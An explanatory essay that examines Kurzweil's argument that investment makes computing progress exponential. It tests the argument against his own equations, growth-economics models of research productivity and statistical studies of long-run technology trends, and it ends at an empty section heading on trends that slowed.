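# Does investment make technological progress exponential? Kurzweil's argument and the evidence

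## What is the argument that investment makes technology advance exponentially?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who forecasts technology by extending trends. His main chart plots how much computation a dollar has bought over the decades. That amount has multiplied at a fairly regular pace. Extending the trend, Kurzweil expects machines to match human intelligence in 2029 and technology to transform human life deeply around 2045, an event he calls the Singularity.

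Many trends stop, so anyone who extends one for decades should give a reason to expect it to last. Kurzweil argues that technological progress leads to more progress. Engineers use better tools to build still better ones, and a technology that gets cheaper and more useful attracts investment, which pays for more research. The investment argument can also be made separately, on the grounds that the trend continues because success attracts investment that produces more success.

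### Exponential growth and the laws that describe it

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every unit of time, so its doubling time stays constant. Suppose $1,000 buys a computer that performs one million calculations per second, and the speed that $1,000 buys doubles every two years, which is growth of about 41 percent a year. After ten years, $1,000 buys 32 million calculations per second, and after twenty years about a billion. If the speed instead rose by one million every two years, it would reach only 11 million after twenty years.

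The quantity in this example is price-performance, which is how much performance a fixed sum of inflation-adjusted money buys. Forecasters like it because it leaves out total spending. If the world buys twice as many computers at the same price, total computing power doubles but price-performance stays the same.

If a quantity starts at P₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it equals P₀ × 2^(t/T). A forecaster can estimate when it will reach a target by counting the doublings needed and multiplying by T. In the example, a thousandfold improvement takes about ten doublings, or twenty years.

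Charts of such trends usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications. The step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and exponential growth appears as a straight line. Kurzweil often uses the example of the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected machines over two years in the 1980s and from 20 million to 80 million over two years a decade later. The earlier rise is invisible on an ordinary chart but as tall as the later one on a logarithmic chart.

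Some trends depart from exponential growth. In superexponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. One kind is double exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially but stays finite at every date. Another is hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date. An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

The number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is the most famous exponential trend, known as Moore's law after Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel. People now use the name loosely for any technology that improves exponentially with time. Moore's law describes how the number of transistors changes over time but doesn't explain what causes the change.

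Under Wright's law, named after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production (all the units ever made), rather than over a fixed period of time as in Moore's law. If the percentage is 20 and the thousandth unit costs $100, the two-thousandth costs $80 and the four-thousandth $64. Cost keeps falling under Wright's law only if people keep spending money to make and buy more of the product, whereas a trend that depended on time alone would continue through a slump. The two laws are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially, because each doubling of cumulative production then takes the same number of years.

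### Better tools and bigger budgets

In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argues that technology advances exponentially because its products and the resources it attracts speed up its further progress. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage supplies the methods for creating the next, and he describes two feedback loops.

One part of the argument is about tools. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, a shorter restatement, gives the history of computer design as the example. Engineers drew the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Engineers now use computers that fill in many details of the next generation's design, and automated factories build the result. Better equipment lets the same number of engineers get more done, so this loop doesn't require anyone's budget to grow.

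The other loop is investment. Kurzweil writes that as a process such as computation becomes more cost-effective, people devote "greater resources" to its further progress. On his account, the tools loop already produces exponential growth, and the investment loop adds what he calls a second level, in which the rate of growth itself grows. His evidence in 2001 was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He had expected a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the plot curved upward. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

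Kurzweil stated the investment loop most explicitly four years later, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He observed that the computer industry had grown from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005, and he inferred that research budgets had grown comparably. This is a plausible account of how better products lead to larger budgets. It doesn't establish how much additional progress the larger budgets produced, since an industry can grow a thousandfold while each researcher in it achieves less than before.

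Kurzweil also says that competition sustains this investment. His own company, Kurzweil Applied Intelligence, sold speech-recognition software, and he recalls in the 2001 essay that every more capable version raised sales. The previous version would sell for perhaps a quarter of the current price, and the company could not give away the one before that. The three surviving competitors stayed close in quality, while others that fell behind, such as Speech Systems, went out of business. Firms in such a market have to spend on improvement.

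The story is good evidence that better products earn more and that firms lose out to rivals if they stop improving. It is weaker evidence that the firms' own spending determined how fast the technology improved. In a 2024 interview in Bessemer's *AI escape velocity*, Kurzweil said he had deliberately left speech recognition for the 1980s because it needed more computation than the text recognition he had worked on in the 1970s. He was waiting for cheaper computers, and other people were funding their development.

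### The informal version

In conversation, people usually describe the investment loop more loosely than Kurzweil does. A technology has a visible success, so journalists write about it, students choose the field, investors fear missing out and governments set up programmes. The extra people and money produce the next success, which attracts more of both. Expectations can also drive investment. If every firm in an industry believes that chips will double in capacity on schedule, each will budget to meet the schedule.

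Kurzweil himself writes about the growing resources, industry revenue, research budgets and market pressure. Publicity and the career choices of talented people are natural additions to the argument, but he doesn't include them when he states the law. He was also wary of treating expectations as the root cause. In 2001 he quoted Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who regarded Moore's law as a set of industry expectations and goals. Kurzweil replied that the trend was one instance of something deeper, the evolution of technology in general.

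Kurzweil's investment loop speeds up a trend that is already exponential. Many people who appeal to investment depart further from him by giving it a more modest and perhaps more important role, which is to keep the trend exponential at all. They think each improvement is harder to find than the last, so progress would slow if budgets did not keep rising.

These versions predict different things. If investment accelerates progress, doubling times should shrink as budgets grow, and freezing spending would return the technology to steady exponential growth. If investment only offsets rising difficulty, doubling times should stay constant as budgets grow, and a freeze would slow progress. A straight line on a logarithmic chart shows exponential growth with a constant doubling time. When budgets are growing, such a line counts against Kurzweil's version of the investment loop and is what the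 more modest version predicts.

### The argument in steps

Both versions need roughly the same chain of premises:

1. **Progress attracts investment.** As a technology gets better or cheaper it earns more, and firms, investors and governments put more money and people into improving it.
2. **Investment speeds research.** The additional money and people bring improvements sooner than they would otherwise have come.
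3. **The gain outweighs any rise in difficulty.** If each further improvement takes more work than the last, budgets grow fast enough to make up for it.
4. **Investment can keep growing.** Customers, skilled workers and the wider economy do not run out before the forecast date.
5. **So the trend can be extended.** A forecaster can carry the line forward and read off a date.

The argument is weakest on the question of how difficult each improvement is. Suppose that a research budget doubles over some period and that the next improvement takes twice as much work as the last one. The pace does not change. If the next improvement takes four times as much work, progress slows to half its former speed despite the larger budget. A feedback loop between investment and progress can therefore exist without producing exponential growth.

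Kurzweil explicitly claims that progress attracts investment, and he mostly takes for granted that investment speeds research. He usually holds that better tools make the next step easier. He grants that any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually stops yielding improvements, but he expects a new method to replace it and says that research money moves to the successor while the old method still has years left.

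Kurzweil gives less support than he seems to for the idea that investment can keep growing. His 2001 essay describes the resources behind an evolutionary process as "relatively unbounded", but the resources he lists are the growing power of the tools themselves and the variety of the environment, by which he means human ingenuity and changing markets. He does not list budgets or the number of people able to do the research.

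### How Kurzweil gets to 2029 and 2045

To predict when human-level AI will arrive, Kurzweil first estimates how much computation a brain performs. In the 2001 essay he multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He then uses the trend to predict that this much computing will cost $1,000 by about 2023. He acknowledges that hardware alone is not enough, so he allows time for software. In 2005 he expected scientists to have effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, largely by studying the brain with ever better scanners. He expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse by text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person, by the end of the 2020s.

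Kurzweil has not always described the calculation in the same way. In a Science Friday radio interview, *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said he had taken about a trillion calculations per second as the human level and found that the trend would reach it in 2029. His 2001 figure was 20,000 times higher. If he meant a trillion per dollar, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁵ calculations per second, still only a twentieth of the 2001 figure.

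Kurzweil would reply that such discrepancies hardly matter, and exponential growth partly supports him. He calculated in 2001 that if the brain were a thousand times more complex than he assumed, machines would match it only about nine years later than he predicted. If he were off by a factor of a billion, the delay would be about 24 years.

The later date comes from a comparison with all of humanity. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed it from the 2005 book. Kurzweil multiplies the computation that $1,000 will buy by the number of thousands of dollars that the world spends on computation each year, and sets the result beside the capacity of all living human brains, which he puts at 10²⁶ calculations per second. At the lower end of his range the sums come out like this:

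| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computation | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Computing power added each year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | about equal | a billion times greater |

Kurzweil places the Singularity in 2045, when he expects a single year's new computers to be a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined. AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason for choosing such a large number, since adding the equivalent of every human brain each year, which he expects in the early 2030s, would seem disruptive enough. The group also notes that he never compares progress in software with progress in hardware, so his argument doesn't establish that the software will be ready on time. Both objections are fair, and they suggest treating 2045 as a rough marker for "well past human level".

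The table also shows that explicit increases in spending contribute little to the projected growth. Kurzweil assumes that yearly spending on computation rises from $10¹¹ to $10¹² by 2030, a factor of ten, or a little over three doublings. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, as he believed in 2005, the world would reach the same yearly total only three or four years later without this increase. After 2030, spending growth contributes nothing, since the billionfold figure can be calculated with spending held constant at $10¹² a year.

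Investment matters a great deal to Kurzweil's date of 2045, though, because his original derivation needs growth that keeps accelerating, and the investment loop is his explanation for the acceleration. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings. He fits them into the dozen or so years between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, so price-performance would have to double about every five months. At a steady rate of one doubling a year, the same increase would take thirty years and end in the early 2060s.

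### Does Kurzweil still give investment as the reason?

Kurzweil hardly uses the investment argument in his recent statements. At the start of *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), the sequel to his 2005 book, he restates the law of accelerating returns: information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design. This explanation includes only the feedback from better tools. *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, his own summary of the book, gives the same explanation, with the example of using one chip to design a better one. He also mentions there that wealth pays for education and health, which create more wealth, but he does not use this to explain the trend in computing.

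In the opening chapters of the 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that corporate investment in AI reached $189 billion in 2022, thirteen times its level a decade earlier. He cites the figure as a sign of how far the field has come since its founding workshop in 1956, but does not say that the spending caused the progress.

A few pages later he gives an example that points the other way. In 1969, he writes, a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert ended most of the funding for neural networks, the approach behind today's AI. The approach recovered decades later, once computers had become powerful enough to run it. By his count, their price-performance rose about 2.8 billionfold between 1969 and 2016. Because better computers revived the field after it lost its funding, the example is evidence against an investment loop within neural-network research. It leaves open whether there was one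 in computing as a whole, since somebody was paying for those better computers all along.

In interviews he goes further and stresses that outside events matter little. He told Bessemer, a venture capital firm, that price-performance had grown by the same amount every year for eighty years, even during wars, when he had thought it might grow faster. He described the investors in the room as able to take advantage of the trend, but did not suggest that they drive it. In a talk in Barcelona in March 2025, transcribed in the collection *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, he again described a smooth curve that had persisted through wars and economic shifts. The magazine Worth reported that he made his case from the same chart at the HumanX conference in San Francisco.

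The smoothness of the curve is hard to reconcile with the idea that funding determines the rate of progress. Wars and depressions change research budgets a lot, and if budgets mattered much, we would expect those changes to leave some trace in the curve. The delay of years before research reaches the market may blur the effect, and a chart of the best machine of each period across many powers of ten can hide a good deal of variation. Either way, Kurzweil cannot easily use the curve's smoothness as evidence for the investment loop.

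He has kept both dates, and in Barcelona he even called 2045 a conservative estimate. But in 2001 he reported that the line on a logarithmic chart bent upward, and in 2024 he told Science Friday that it was "absolutely straight". The 2024 book puts the doubling time at about sixteen months, compared with the one year he gave in 2001 and 2005. At the sixteen-month pace, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in about 2034, close to the original schedule, but the thirty further doublings would take another forty years and end in the 2070s.

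Kurzweil may no longer rely on that calculation. He now describes the Singularity as the point when people connect their brains to computers in the cloud and expand their intelligence a millionfold, a lower target than a billion times the intelligence of all humanity. But the original argument for 2045 still requires doubling times to shrink, whether through the investment loop or for some other reason.

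## What does Kurzweil's mathematical model assume about spending?

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), a six-page appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, sets out a mathematical model by Kurzweil in which doubling times keep shrinking. Spending enters the model at only one point, so it is fairly easy to see what he assumes about it and how much depends on that assumption.

### Exponential growth without spending

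The model follows two quantities over time. V is the power of computation, in calculations per second per unit of cost, which makes it a measure of price-performance. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil links them with two equations:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the speed at which knowledge accumulates, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed numbers. According to the first equation, twice the knowledge gives computers that are twice as good for the money. According to the second, computers that are twice as good add to knowledge twice as fast. Putting the first into the second gives

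dW/dt = c₁c₂W

so knowledge grows at a speed proportional to the amount of knowledge there already is. A savings account with a fixed interest rate behaves in the same way. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the starting amount and e is about 2.718. This is exponential growth, and since V is proportional to W, price-performance grows exponentially too. If c₁c₂ is 0.35, both double about every two years.

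This is the tools loop from Kurzweil's verbal argument. No budget appears in it, and neither do any researchers.

Kurzweil calls the equation V = c₁W conservative because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. A better circuit and a better algorithm that each double a computer's speed will together quadruple it. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) tried a version in which each equal addition to knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor. If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add to knowledge at a speed proportional to their power, computing power reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec thought this version too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. Still, his result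 means that growth in Kurzweil's model stays exponential because of the "conservative" equation, and that a different and not obviously worse choice would have produced a different kind of growth.

### Adding spending

To get growth that accelerates, Kurzweil brings in N, the resources that people deploy for computation. He assumes that N grows exponentially, at a rate c₄:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

He also assumes that knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V, so that twice the spending on equally good computers adds knowledge twice as fast:

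dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂N × W

The growth rate of knowledge used to be the fixed number c₁c₂. Now it is c₁c₂N, which rises in step with spending. The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

where exp[x] is another way of writing e^x. One exponential sits inside another, hence the name double exponential. (In the 2001 essay Kurzweil made a slip at this step. The formula he printed there simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises in a straight line and not exponentially. The 2005 version is right.)

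Spending has an enormous effect in this model. Suppose price-performance initially doubles every two years. If spending on computers stays constant for twenty years, price-performance doubles ten times and improves about a thousandfold. If spending instead grows by 10 percent a year, it is 6.7 times higher at the end of the period, and the doubling time has fallen from two years to less than four months. Over the twenty years, price-performance doubles thirty times and improves about a billionfold.

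Kurzweil gives too little attention to the case of constant spending. If N is fixed, the growth rate c₁c₂N is also fixed, and the model gives ordinary exponential growth forever. Kurzweil's equations therefore don't support the claim that rising investment keeps progress exponential, since in them progress is exponential even when investment doesn't rise.

### Where does the growth in spending come from?

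In Kurzweil's verbal argument, progress attracts resources, but his equation for spending (N) includes neither computing power per unit cost (V) nor knowledge (W). Spending grows over time at the same rate whether computers improve quickly, slowly or not at all. The model therefore includes the effect of spending on progress, but it assumes the growth in spending instead of deriving it from progress.

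Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, writes that it is not clear why the resources for computation should grow at a steady rate of their own, when a more knowledgeable world would presumably have a larger economy to supply them. He adds that any feedback from knowledge to resources would make the solution reach infinity at a finite date. That is nearly right, though there is a narrow exception, to which Kurzweil appeals. So if Kurzweil added his own investment loop to his equations, they would no longer give the double exponential he wants.

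N also measures the wrong kind of spending for the argument, because it counts purchases of computers rather than spending on research. Kurzweil defined it in 2001 as "Expenditures for computation", and he multiplies it by V to get the total computation that the world can perform. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a selection of essays for the book's fifteenth anniversary, illustrates the growing resources with the number of chips that factories make. A bank that buys machines to process payments raises N as much as a chip designer who buys the same machines to simulate circuits, while a laboratory that hires a thousand more physicists doesn't raise it at all. The two kinds of spending would be the same if computers did the research themselves, but they didn't in the century from which Kurzweil took his data.

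Those data can also be used to check the model, though Kurzweil doesn't do so. The appendix gives a formula fitted to the price-performance of twentieth-century machines, and it has the same double exponential form as the solution above. On the fitted curve, the doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to a little over one year in 2000, so the growth rate rises 3.4-fold over the century. In the model, the growth rate is proportional to spending, so spending on computation should also have risen 3.4-fold, or about 1.2 percent a year.

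Kurzweil's own account of the industry's growth shows that spending rose far more than that. If the model were right, even a thousandfold rise in spending would have cut a doubling time of three years to about one day. Something must have absorbed nearly all of the extra money. Perhaps most computer purchases contribute nothing to the design of better computers, or perhaps better designs became much harder to find, but the model leaves out both possibilities.

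### The economists' version

Economists who study growth use an equation that is similar to Kurzweil's but allows for rising difficulty. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, write it in this form:

growth rate of A = α · S · A^(−β)

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip. S is research effort, measured as an effective number of researchers, which is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. A budget that grows only as fast as wages therefore does not increase S. α is a constant, and α · A^(−β) is research productivity, the percentage improvement from each unit of research effort.

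The exponent β determines how fast research productivity falls as the technology improves. If β is zero, productivity doesn't fall, and the same team can deliver the same percentage improvement every year. If β is 1, research productivity halves each time the technology doubles, so the next doubling takes twice as much work as the last. If β is 0.2, research productivity falls by about 13 percent with each doubling.

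Kurzweil's model is the case in which β is zero. In his equation, knowledge grows at the rate c₁c₂N, so c₁c₂ corresponds to α, N corresponds to S, and W doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The best-known model of this type is in the economist Paul Romer's 1990 paper *Endogenous Technological Change*, in which the stock of human capital determines the rate of growth. Bloom and colleagues report that most papers on economic growth in the decade before theirs still assumed constant research productivity.

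Romer's model uses skilled people as its input, rather than computers as Kurzweil's does. It also explains the research effort instead of assuming it, because the investment comes from firms that expect to profit from it. But in both models, a permanent increase in resources permanently raises the growth rate. If the number of researchers doubles, the technology improves at twice the percentage rate from then on.

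Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had objected to this in 1995 because the number of researchers in the United States had grown enormously over the twentieth century, while the economy's growth rate had stayed level or declined. His solution was to let β be greater than zero. A positive β represents the idea that researchers make the easy discoveries first and the remaining ones take more effort. β has to be measured for each technology, and a later section covers the measurements. For chips, Bloom and colleagues estimate it at about 0.2, which is the value used in the examples below.

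### When research effort grows steadily

If β is greater than zero and research effort grows at a constant rate g, the technology settles into exponential growth at the rate g/β.

The reason is that the growth rate of A can only stay constant if S · A^(−β) stays constant. Research effort has to rise exactly fast enough to cancel the fall in research productivity, and research productivity falls at β times the rate at which the technology improves. So g must equal β times the growth rate of A. With β at 0.2, research effort that grows by 7 percent a year supports a technology that grows by 35 percent a year. (These are continuously compounded rates. A continuous 35 percent is the same as a doubling every two years, or 41 percent over a full year.)

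This is the more modest version of the investment argument in mathematical form. It fits a straight line on a logarithmic chart without fine adjustment, because research productivity drops and slows progress when the technology gets ahead of the line, and research becomes easier and speeds progress up when it falls behind.

Increasing budgets also has a different effect from the one in Kurzweil's model. Suppose that governments and firms double research effort overnight, and it then keeps growing by 7 percent a year. When β is zero, this permanently doubles the growth rate. When β is 0.2, the growth rate doubles at first and then drifts back to 35 percent. The technology ends up 32 times better than it would otherwise have been, which puts it ten years ahead of schedule. To raise the growth rate permanently, research effort would have to grow by more than 7 percent a year.

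### When research effort stands still

If research effort stops growing, the difference between a β of zero and a small β takes a while to show. With S constant, the equation has the solution

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + β·g₀·t)^(1/β)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. A^β rises in a straight line, and A itself is that straight line raised to the power 1/β. For β = 0.2, this means the fifth power of a straight line, which still grows fast but isn't exponential. The table gives the improvement over the starting level when g₀ is 35 percent. The column for β = 0 is the exponential that a forecaster would have drawn.

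| Years of constant research effort | β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33-fold | 14-fold | 4.5-fold |
| 20 | 1,100-fold | 80-fold | 8-fold |
| 40 | 1.2 million-fold | 790-fold | 15-fold |

With β at 0.2, the growth rate falls from 35 percent to about 21 percent after ten years and 15 percent after twenty. The doubling time lengthens from two years to a little over three and then to almost five. A thousandfold improvement takes 43 years, compared with 20 under exponential growth.

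In the first five years the technology improves 4.5-fold instead of 5.8-fold. That gap is about a third of one doubling, small enough to be hard to see in the scatter of an ordinary chart. A forecaster who tracked only the technology could miss the slowdown for years after budgets had stalled. Tracking budgets as well would let them expect it in advance.

### When progress pays for the research

None of this is yet a feedback loop, since research effort has either grown at a given rate or stood still. To close the loop, research effort has to depend on the technology itself. A simple way to do this is to let S rise in proportion to A^s, where s measures how strongly progress attracts research. If s is 0.2, research effort rises by about 15 percent each time the technology doubles. The equation becomes

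growth rate of A = constant × A^(s − β)

and the outcome depends on which of the two exponents is larger:

- **If s is greater than β,** progress brings in research faster than it uses up easy ideas. The growth rate keeps rising, and growth is hyperbolic.
- **If s equals β,** the two effects cancel, and growth is exponential.
- **If s is less than β,** the growth rate falls. The technology goes on improving, but more slowly than an exponential.

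Small differences in s have large consequences. Taking β as 0.2 and a starting growth rate of 35 percent again:

| s | Extra research effort for each doubling of the technology | Improvement after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 80-fold |
| 0.1 | 7% | 200-fold |
| 0.2 | 15% | 1,100-fold |
| 0.3 | 23% | 170,000-fold, and infinite after 29 years |

In the second row, success attracts investment, but progress still slows down. The investment argument therefore holds only if research effort responds to progress at least as strongly as difficulty does.

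The value of s depends partly on how much more computing customers buy when its price falls, as the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q, explained in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005). When the price of a calculation halves, customers spend more in total only if they buy more than twice as many calculations. Economists describe this response by the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in purchases for each 1 percent fall in price. If the elasticity is above one, spending on computing rises as computing gets cheaper, but if it is below one, computing becomes nearly free and shrinks as a share of the economy. Quiggin's impression in 2005 was that the elasticity was slightly above one.

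If the elasticity were 1.2, spending on computing would rise by 15 percent each time price-performance doubles. If chip firms put a fixed share of their revenue into research and wages don't change, s is 0.2. This equals the estimate of β for chips, so the loop would be just strong enough to keep progress exponential. But Quiggin's figure of 1.2 was only an impression, and if the elasticity were 1.1, the loop would be too weak.

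It would also be strange to rely on s exactly matching β, because nothing pushes customers' demand for computing towards the rate at which chip design gets harder. Economists call a result that holds only at one exact value a knife-edge, and Quiggin's title refers to a similar knife-edge in his own calculation.

Budgets also rise for reasons unrelated to the technology, such as a growing population or world economy, and this gives a sturdier way to combine the loop with exponential growth. Suppose these outside causes alone would make research effort grow at a rate n, and progress increases effort further with strength s. If s is less than β, the technology eventually grows exponentially at the rate n/(β − s). With β at 0.2, s at 0.1 and outside growth of 3.5 percent a year, the technology grows by 35 percent a year, twice as fast as it would without the loop. This seems to be the most defensible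 form of the investment argument. The loop amplifies outside growth, and the trend lasts only as long as that growth does.

Doubling the number of researchers in a field may less than double its output, because they duplicate one another's work. Growth economists allow for this by raising S to a power λ (lambda), usually no greater than one. The investment loop then requires λ times s, rather than s alone, to be at least equal to β. Bloom and colleagues set λ to one in their main results, partly because their measure of research effort already gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less. If λ is below one, this condition is harder to meet and the loop is weaker than the table suggests.

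### Why Kurzweil rejects infinite growth

In Kurzweil's model β is zero, so any s above zero makes growth hyperbolic. With s at 0.2 and a starting growth rate of 35 percent, price-performance would become infinite after 14 years. Moravec worked out a case of this in 1999. He assumed, as Kurzweil does, that the power of each computer grows in proportion to knowledge, but he also assumed that the number of computers does. Knowledge then follows the tangent function, which reaches infinity in a finite time.

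Kurzweil discusses such solutions in the appendix. He notes that if knowledge grows at a speed proportional to W^a, any exponent a above 1 gives infinite knowledge at a finite date. He rejects this result because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because he says the trends so far match a double exponential.

The first reason is weak because it would also count against his own solution. A double exponential never reaches infinity, but it quickly passes any finite limit that matter and energy might set. Kurzweil accepts that his curve must eventually stop for this reason, and someone who preferred the hyperbolic curve could accept the same. As Sandberg argues, a model that goes to infinity can still describe events well until something outside the model intervenes. His example is world population, which several researchers fitted with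 a hyperbolic curve. The fit was reportedly good until about 1970, when growth fell below the curve.

The second reason is better because data could in principle decide between the curves. It depends on whether the upward bend in Kurzweil's chart is real, which has to be tested statistically.

Kurzweil also derives the double exponential in a way that doesn't involve spending. He suggests that the value of a network to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, so knowledge, W, might grow at the rate W + W ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm. This equation is the narrow exception to Sandberg's claim about feedback. Moravec had solved it in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), confirming that it gives a double exponential and doesn't reach infinity in finite time. He also found that a small change, squaring the logarithm, makes knowledge reach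 infinity in finite time again.

The philosopher Toby Ord examines the same gap between exponential and infinite growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He thinks a logarithmic term is plausible if it comes from a separate source, such as weak benefits researchers get from one another's work. But he considers the range of suitable equations narrow, and notes that growth could easily fall outside it if ideas become harder to find. In the terms used above, W ln W leads to a double exponential only if β is zero.

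Ord then gives an argument that supports Kurzweil more than either of the reasons in the appendix. The equations so far treat feedback as instantaneous, so each tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next. In practice improvements arrive in rounds, because someone has to design, build and start using the better tools before they can help with the next generation. If each round adds A² to A, a rule that gives infinite growth when feedback is instantaneous, then a level that starts at 1 rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and it is still finite after any number of rounds. If every round also takes some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so the technology grows as a double exponential instead of becoming infinite.

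With a minimum time per round, Kurzweil could let progress attract spending, as his verbal argument requires, and still get a double exponential. He would have to give up the claim that the acceleration comes from spending that grows at its own steady rate, but he has little reason to keep it. This repair works only if s is greater than β, because a minimum time per round removes the infinity but doesn't make the next improvement easier to find.

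## Do technologies really improve exponentially over decades?

Kurzweil's claim about the past covers much more than computers. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber collected several of his statements in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. In 2005 he wrote that every aspect of information technology was growing exponentially, and in a later book he called the trajectories "amazingly precise". He long claimed that the price-performance of computers, for which he has his best data, grew even faster than exponentially.

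In 2001, Kurzweil plotted 49 machines, from the mechanical devices that processed the 1890 US census to the personal computer on which he dictated his essay. The machines in between used relays, vacuum tubes or separate transistors. He argued that whenever engineers reached the limits of one of these technologies, another replaced it and improved faster. On his chart, the doubling time fell from three years to two and then to one.

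Others who plotted similar data found a similar shape. Moravec (1998), in *Robot*, estimated that computing performance rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, with still faster progress afterwards. Those gains equal one doubling every four years in the first period and every two years in the second. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who maintains Kurzweil's chart, extended it to 2016. His post *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) describes a double exponential that has held for more than a century, with price-performance doubling every year for the past thirty years.

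Those two statements don't fit together well. If the doubling time stayed at one year for thirty years, growth was simply exponential. On the double exponential that Kurzweil fitted to his data, the doubling time should have shortened by about 30 percent over such a span. His own account, with its three periods and three doubling times, fits a series of separate exponentials at least as well as a smooth double exponential. The difference matters for the investment argument because a feedback loop should keep shortening the doubling time, while a few one-off changes in technology would shorten it only a few times.

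### Testing the bend

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the bend statistically on data that Kurzweil had not chosen. The data came from a 2006 publication by two engineering researchers, Koh and Magee, who divided information technology into storage, transport and calculation. For each function they recorded performance and performance relative to cost, which made six series. Storage runs from punch cards to magnetic and optical disks, transport from single cables to optical ones, and calculation from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century.

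Nagy and colleagues kept only the data points that beat every earlier one. The database has many gaps, but with this rule they needed data only on the best machine of each period.

Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series, which assumes exponential growth. Their method also treats each point's distance from the line as independent of its neighbours' distances. But a technology that is ahead of its trend in one year is usually still ahead in the next, so a long run of points above the line contains less information than the same number of independent points would. Nagy and colleagues allowed for this and replaced the straight line with a family of curves whose shape depends on a single parameter. Growth is exponential when the parameter is zero, slower than exponential when it is positive, and hyperbolic when it is negative. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling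 time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero. With the parameter at −0.1, for example, a technology that now doubles every two years would become infinitely good in 29 years.

The feedback equation in the previous section produces these same curves. If progress attracts research with strength s, and nothing else makes research effort grow, the shape parameter equals β − s. The parameter would therefore be negative if the investment loop were stronger than the rise in difficulty.

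The parameter was negative and statistically significant for all six measures, so a constant doubling time doesn't fit any of them. The bend in Kurzweil's chart is therefore probably real, at least until the early 2000s, and it isn't specific to the machines he chose or even to computing.

Nagy and colleagues then compared the hyperbolic curve with two others, using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises a curve for each extra number needed to describe it.

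| Curve | Doubling time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | Rejected for all six measures |
| Hyperbolic | Shrinks to zero at a finite date | Beat the double exponential on four of six |
| Two exponentials joined at a kink | Changes once | Beat the hyperbolic curve on five of six |
| Double exponential (Kurzweil's) | Keeps shrinking but never reaches zero | Third in a very close race |

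The exponential was rejected, but the differences between the other curves were too small to show which is right. The curves lie close together over the period with data and diverge widely afterwards. Even if growth is hyperbolic, the date when performance would become infinite is too uncertain to mean much.

So we can't tell from the data which explanation of the acceleration is right. A strong investment loop would produce a hyperbolic curve, and Kurzweil derived a double exponential from steadily growing spending. A single kink needs no feedback and could come from the change from mechanical to electronic calculation. The economist William Nordhaus found a major break around the Second World War in his series on computing speed. Nagy and colleagues don't treat their kinks as technological revolutions, and they expect the kinked curve to forecast badly, because a model that allows one unexplained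 change gives no reason to rule out another.

They also suggest an explanation of shrinking doubling times that doesn't involve spending. If engineers can build each record-breaking machine only once many separate advances are all ready, then, with some further assumptions about costs and about how long the advances take, performance follows the same family of curves. It can grow exponentially, faster or slower, depending on the pattern of waiting times. This is only a possible mechanism, but it means that acceleration by itself isn't evidence for the investment loop.

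Nagy and colleagues warn that a curve may predict the future badly even if it fits the past well. This warning is important because their data come from Koh and Magee, who published in 2006, just as several of the best-known trends in computing were breaking.

### Trends that slowed or stopped

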